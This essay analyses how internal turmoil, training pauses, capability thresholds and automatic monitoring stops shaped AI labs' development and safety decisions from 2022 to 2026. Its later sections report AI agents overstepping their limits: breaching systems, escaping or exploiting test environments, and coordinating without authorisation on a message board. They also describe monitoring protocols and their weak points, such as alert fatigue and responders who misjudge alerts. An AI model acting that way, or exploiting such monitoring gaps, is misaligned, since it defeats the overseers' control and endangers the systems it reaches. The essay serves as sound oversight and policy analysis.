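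In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red". A January 2023 New York Times report, republished by Khaleej Times, describes Google's response, drawing partly on an internal slide presentation. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the company's review council met to discuss plans for new products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, held several meetings with executives and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023.

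Google also changed how it approved AI products, using a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" to push its fairness and ethics staff to approve them more quickly. Development teams would do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety stayed priorities for chatbot search. For other products, Google aimed to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google's own comparison showed that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content.

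The pressure spread beyond Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees were circulating memos urging their company to speed up its AI approvals.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In April, Bloomberg reported that the manager who ran ethics reviews had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment. In both accounts, people with authority went ahead after receiving the warning.

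### What had held Google back

Google was late to offer the public a chatbot and late to build a model as good as GPT-4, and the two delays probably had different causes.

Executives' caution explains most of the first delay. Google could hardly have launched Bard in under four months if the technology had been far from ready, although its engineers had improved it since 2021. It is harder to say how much of the caution was about safety. The slides listed the technology's main risks as copyright, privacy and antitrust, which are mostly legal dangers to Google. Google also earned $149 billion a year from search, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertising.

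The timing suggests that commercial caution mattered at least as much as safety. LaMDA did not become safer in December 2022, but Google became more willing to release something like it within weeks, once waiting became the greater commercial risk. A defender of Google could reply that ChatGPT's popularity was real evidence that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. That is a fair point about embarrassing errors, but ChatGPT's popularity provided little evidence about rarer and more serious harms.

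Duplicated work better explains the second delay. Safety review can't have caused it, because Google had no model at GPT-4's level to approve. Google's Brain team and DeepMind had been building large language models separately. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's GLaM appeared five days apart in December 2021, and DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM appeared six days apart the following spring.

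The second pair shows how this could waste computing power. DeepMind had built Chinchilla to show that most large models were too big for the amount of text they learned from, and that about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter was best. The Brain team's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens, fewer than 1.5 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the Brain team would have made better use of the same computing power by training a model about a quarter of the size on nearly four times as much text. The two teams may have talked privately, but by then the Brain team had already used the computing power.

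### The merger

Pichai announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain on 20 April 2023 and promised that one focused team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions" (Hassabis, 2023, *Announcing Google DeepMind*). He also set up a new scientific board to oversee research across the combined unit. Reporters saw the merger as an attempt to avoid falling further behind (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*).

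The merger seems to have worked, though slowly. Google released Gemini 1.0 within eight months. By May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro was less than 2 points behind GPT-4o, and in March 2025, almost two years after the merger, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on the index. Google also spent heavily on computing power throughout, so the new structure doesn't explain all of the progress. Still, a reorganization that stops two teams from doing the same job removes an existing source of delay, and that may outweigh temporary confusion over who reports to whom.

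The advantage did not last. Google took the lead again with Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in March 2026 it was still only 9 points behind Anthropic in a ranking based on users' votes, where both scored around 1,500 (Stanford HAI, 2026). In May Pichai said the next flagship would arrive in June, but it never came out. FutureSearch estimated that month that DeepMind was six to nine months behind the best language models. By early September Google's best model ranked tenth on another index, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), and Meta's Wang was mocking it in public.

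Internal trouble may have contributed to the delay of Gemini 4. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites an earlier Axios report that attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. But Shao gives two technical reasons. Google discarded several candidates for the flagship because they were not much better than its small, cheap Flash models. Google was also short of computing power, and Flash models need less of it to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Google released four Flash models in the same period. If exhausted or distracted managers had been the main problem, those models should have been delayed too.

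The change of leadership can't have caused the missed deadline, because Hassabis did not give up running Google DeepMind until August. He explained in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Dean, Google's most senior AI scientist, left the company at the same time. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a small group of cybersecurity partners, and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Losing both leaders did not stop the lab from finishing a model that was already well advanced.

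### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). Google had declared its own code red in response to OpenAI three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI put off work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*). Altman wrote that these projects were delayed, not cancelled (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By March, the company was testing advertisements.

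GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and scored 153.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4. The surge can't have produced that model, since Altman's memo already promised a new one for the following week. OpenAI's later progress is a better test. It gained 4.9 points in the 133 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. That is about 13 points a year, roughly the trend for the best models. Perhaps OpenAI would have fallen below the trend without the code red. The memo was also about the quality of ChatGPT as a product, which the index does not measure well.

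The code red slowed some research. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing power, and people close to the company told the Financial Times that those who did not work on language models often got too little or none. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, wanted to study how models could keep learning after training. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests, and he left in January after seven years. Mark Chen denied the broader claim and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power.

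Tworek's project was capability work too. A model that keeps learning after release would be harder to review in advance, so OpenAI may have made its future safety reviews easier by turning him down, presumably without intending to.

### The order to drop side projects

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had been "distracted by side quests" and that "fragmentation has been slowing us down" (Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*). She was saying directly that scattered attention slows a lab's work, although she was also justifying cuts. Altman and Chen reviewed which projects to scale back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

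Besides closing Sora, OpenAI gave up handling purchases inside ChatGPT (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company moved the Sora team to robotics and to models that simulate the physical world. It later wound down its Atlas browser and combined the teams behind ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.5 followed in April and Astra in September, and in July business customers brought in more revenue than consumers for the first time.

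The order did less to save leaders' time. Within weeks Simo went on medical leave, and she wrote that she had postponed tests and treatment to avoid missing a day of work. Her absence added to Brockman's load and, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, left three other executives to divide the business side. That same week Simo had announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show. On 17 April three more leaders left, including Kevin Weil, the former product chief, and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora (SentiSense's *OpenAI Sheds 'Side Quests', Leadership, and Personnel in Major Pivot*). OpenAI also kept its plans for chips, data centres, consumer devices and humanoid robots, as eWeek notes, and each of these needs decisions from senior leaders.

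There is also no sign that the cuts gave safety more attention, since Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety teams in the same month.

### People who leave

A departure can slow one lab and speed up another. After Google refused to release LaMDA, Shazeer and De Freitas left and founded a rival chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini. Because of its caution, Google delayed a product and lost two leading researchers for almost three years, while a similar chatbot still reached the market.

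The effect of departures on the most advanced models depends on where people go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs start level, and that one gains 15 points a year and the other 12. If a team worth 2 points a year moves from the faster lab to the slower one, the faster lab will gain 13 and the slower one 14. After a year the best model is 1 point weaker, but the race is closer, which gives both labs a reason to shorten their reviews. If the team moves the other way, the best model is 2 points stronger. In practice people also take ideas with them, which can help the new lab while the old one still has them, so departures may speed up the field as a whole.

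Safety staff also move between labs. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She still uses her expertise at Anthropic, but it has far fewer consumers, and most of the people she was trying to protect stayed with ChatGPT.

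The date someone leaves is a poor guide to when the damage occurs. Andrew Tulloch, a prominent researcher at Meta, put off leaving until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). If many people do this, departures will cluster just after successful launches and look harmless, and the damage will appear in the next model or the one after. Someone who has decided to leave may also stop taking on long projects months before going.

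### How long the brake lasts

Internal friction seems to slow capability work, but mostly work that needs a new decision from executives. A training run they have already approved can continue through a boardroom fight, while a new store, a new research direction or a request for computing power has to wait. A crisis that lasts days visibly delays products by weeks. At a rebuilt lab like Meta's, the delay could be anywhere from two weeks to eight months, depending on which earlier models one counts. The longest delays came from disagreements that never turned into a crisis, such as Google's years of running two competing teams.

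Internal turmoil is a poor way to slow the development of dangerous models. It hardly affects the large training runs that produce them, and unlike a deliberate pause, it doesn't direct the extra time to safety work. If friction delays a lab by four months, its leaders may also try to make up the time by cutting the next review short. Google and OpenAI both declared a code red when they thought a rival had overtaken them, and Google's included faster ethics reviews and a higher tolerance for risk.

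## Pauses, thresholds and automatic stops

A lab whose leaders are short of time for safety decisions can pause training, which should give them more time, or set rules in advance, which should make each decision quicker. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried both.

### What OpenAI stopped

Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, and staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*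 (2026).

Astra's test results led to a further halt. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that after a few days of tests it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It then stopped any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026).

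Altman had told a podcast audience on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace development, according to Forkast. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in an unsigned post on 18 August, saying it wanted the time to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It had used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring.

All of this is engineering work, and the people who needed more time for it were mostly engineers. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the breach, but it did not give meeting dates or name any decision the committee had changed. TNW noted that the company had not said who decided on the August slowdown.

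The slowdown also created work for managers, and a pause in training can leave senior people busier than before. Within about a month, somebody had to decide which jobs could resume, whether Astra was Critical, whether to restart the largest run and how to rewrite the framework.

### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents it reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the labs' pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

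In September, Amodei called for a slower pace so that work on preventing risks could keep up. "We must make wise use of the time we gain," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

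No incident prompted this delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that build stronger models to projects that included alignment.

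| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training of unreleased models | Pretraining of the next model |
| For how long | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Why | The breach, then Astra's test results | Two incidents | A precaution |
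| Published record of leaders' deliberations | None | None | None |

The November delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the effect at a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six-week delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

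Some readers doubted that the pause was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just pretrained one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic could address this doubt in January by publishing the security and alignment standards it lacked in November and showing that it now meets them.

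### Time before and after the test results

The timing of a delay affects the quality of decisions. Anthropic's six weeks come before the next model exists, so there are no test results to consider. They are useful for preparing defences, but they do not lengthen the review after the model is built.

A smaller measure in the same essay may help deliberation more. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström dismisses the offer as far too small. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to about 85.

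A 14-day wait would certainly do little to slow the whole race. Lifland's group expects that applying it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the forecasting model from Lifland's group, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm the group's. Both estimated delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

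But two weeks is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic gave its alignment review before making Mythos Preview widely available to employees. Staff would have a finished model to examine and could still change their minds about relying on it. The wait covers only capability research, however, so employees could use a worrying model for other work on the first day.

Neither lab has shown that its leaders used any of these pauses to deliberate. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, so its top executives were presumably very busy early in the six weeks. They may not have needed much time, because they could decide in an afternoon to move 100 engineers to securing a model's weights, even though the work itself takes months.

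Leaders' priorities therefore explain the pauses better than a shortage of executive time does. Safety work grew when leaders chose to give it staff and computing power, and nobody has suggested that a lack of time had kept them from doing so earlier.

### The argument over OpenAI's Critical threshold

A threshold should save attention because leaders debate it once, at a calm time, and afterwards only have to check whether a model has crossed it. The turnaround time that Everest climbers agree on before their ascent works the same way, because they only have to check a watch to apply it.

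OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much harder to read. A model meets it in either of two ways, according to OpenAI:

- It can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

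Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, several outside experts thought its models had already met the definition of Critical. In a Fortune article of 25 July, Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that it met the definition on a plain reading, but said the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than those in the breach, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

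OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. In September it said Astra was the first model it was designating Critical, and Astra had played no part in the breach. This implies that the research model behind most of the attack either fell short of the threshold or never received a formal rating.

People could dispute at least five terms in the first half of the definition: working attacks, all severity levels, many systems, well-protected critical ones, and no human help. If two reviewers have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In the other cases, somebody senior has to settle the argument, unless the second half clearly applies.

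A similar argument had taken place in February. Experts said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when this capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not shown. Whoever was right, staff were spending time debating the meaning of a rule that was intended to prevent debate.

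The threshold worked better in August because OpenAI acted on a lower standard of proof. A few days into testing, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it tightened its controls. The formal finding took about another 25 days, but the delay did less harm because the controls were already in place.

A threshold also needs a rule for when work can resume, and that rule is harder to write. OpenAI restarted its largest run after putting new security requirements in place, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Whether new requirements are good enough is an open-ended question that can't be settled with a test score.

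Whether thresholds save time overall depends on how many models fall close to the line. Suppose a lab releases 13 models a year and its CEO would spend 6 hours on each without a threshold, or 78 hours. With a threshold, a clear case takes half an hour and a borderline one takes 20. If b models are borderline, the total in hours is

0.5(13 − b) + 20b

With three borderline models, this comes to 65 hours, so the threshold saves time. With four, it comes to 84.5, and the CEO would have spent less time without the threshold. These figures are invented, but the number of borderline cases is likely to rise as a lab's models approach its highest threshold.

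### Anthropic's dropped promise

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, an executive cited competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition by lab employees with 1,386 signatories, similarly says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it together. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan signed. Anthropic's leaders evidently had time to think about pausing, but objected to doing it alone.

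Dropping the rule probably makes each later decision slower. Leaders who once had to ask whether the company's safeguards were adequate may now also consider how dangerous competitors' models are and what the company would lose by delaying. A counterargument is that a rule saves no time if leaders don't intend to follow it, because they will spend hours looking for an interpretation that lets them continue.

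Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a model anyway. So it may still pause, but outsiders can no longer predict when, which is roughly Adler's complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That threshold isn't tied to any measurement, so Anthropic's leaders would have to notice that they had changed their minds while racing competitors, which gives them strong reasons not to notice.

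Lifland's group would prefer governments to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would require less judgement, because computing power is easier to measure than danger. Lifland doubts that decisions to block particular models can avoid being contested, given how poorly researchers can measure risk. But a cap would restrict harmless research as much as dangerous research, and leaders would still have to decide what to do with the models they were allowed to build.

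### Stopping a test without asking an executive

OpenAI's new escalation rules save executives' time more directly, since they let staff, and eventually software, stop a test without waiting for anyone senior. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes a mixture of rules already in use and plans:

| What happens | Who acts | Response | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring finds worrying activity | Software | Notifies security and research staff, ideally within 30 minutes | In use |
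| An agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary | Software | Pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour | In use |
| Thirty minutes pass and the teams can't show conclusively that it is a false alarm | The paged teams | Pause the activity | In use |
| Nobody answers the page | Software | Ends the test | Planned |
| Somebody wants to restart | A person or team with that authority | Approves or refuses | Planned |

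OpenAI is also drawing up severity levels, which will define what behaviour staff must escalate and how to respond at each level. Examples of such behaviour include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board that staff saw in May. For training runs, OpenAI plans to distinguish problems it must contain immediately from those it can correct during the run or before the next one.

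OpenAI's planned decision rights cover who can pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but the company has not said who will hold each one. Until it does, a responder who wants to stop an important run may still hesitate and call a manager.

The 30-minute rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so the agents kept running until they caused an internal service to fail a week later. Under the new rule, a serious alert should lead to an answer or a pause within about an hour. The June alert would have been hard to dismiss as a false alarm, because responders had confirmed that the agents were behaving oddly.

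A tired responder could still decide that hacking is normal in a hacking test. The planned automatic stop will help when nobody answers, but not when a responder misjudges the danger. OpenAI also writes that the teams are "expected" to pause, which is weaker than requiring them to.

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the system sends 20 of its most serious alerts a week, and six people spend half an hour on each. That takes 60 hours of specialists' time a week and none of the CEO's. If one alert in 200 is real, staff will see a real one about every ten weeks, and by then they may have learned to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. This tradeoff is reasonable if executives' attention is the scarcer resource.

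Anthropic's version needs less human attention at the start. Nolan describes a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt by a model to escape a test or exploit its environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. The system can act while staff are asleep, but only against behaviour it can detect.

OpenAI has handed some of these decisions to its customers. If its monitoring pauses a task that Astra is doing in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. Users in a hurry will be tempted to approve the action without checking it, as a busy executive might.

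Restarting a test will still take senior people's time, and pressure to meet a launch date is most likely to matter at this step. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after responders found signs of a serious break-in. The automatic stops will achieve little if the person responsible for the launch can approve a restart alone.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

More outsiders may soon check the labs' work. In passages Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations those agencies license.

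Each new frontier model would then need two assessments before the company considered releasing it. Someone senior would have to read both for the assessments to affect the company's decisions.

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. Labs need clear rules on what staff can tell these evaluators. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his contact with METR suggests how much trouble unclear rules can cause. If employees need a manager's approval for every conversation with an evaluator, the approvals will take up a lot of managers' time.

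David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a regulator for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This is a good answer to the fear that regulation will destroy competition, but it doesn't address the time reviews take, since a restaurant doesn't put a new and poorly understood product through inspection every few weeks.

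The same objection applies to leaders' time, because every reviewer sends questions to the same few people. Suppose a CEO would spend ten hours checking a model's safety case alone. One good reviewer would save the CEO six of those hours, and each additional reviewer would halve the checking time that remains. But every reviewer would also need three hours of the CEO's time for meetings and replies.

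| Reviewers | Hours of checking left for the CEO | Hours spent on reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 |

In this invented example, the first reviewer saves the CEO three hours, but with four reviewers the CEO spends more time than with none. An extra reviewer could still be worth having, since catching one dangerous mistake matters far more than a few hours of a CEO's time. But the objection is right that adding reviewers doesn't automatically relieve a shortage of attention, which also follows from Simon's rule.

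A lab can reduce the demands on its managers' attention by giving all its reviewers the same evidence and having one person collect their questions. It can reduce them further by letting a reviewer hold up a release without first persuading the CEO. Inspectors at American nuclear plants don't need an owner's attention to do their job, because their agency can close the plant. If a lab's outside evaluators had similar power, the CEO would have to get involved only when the evaluators found a serious problem or the CEO wanted to challenge their decision.
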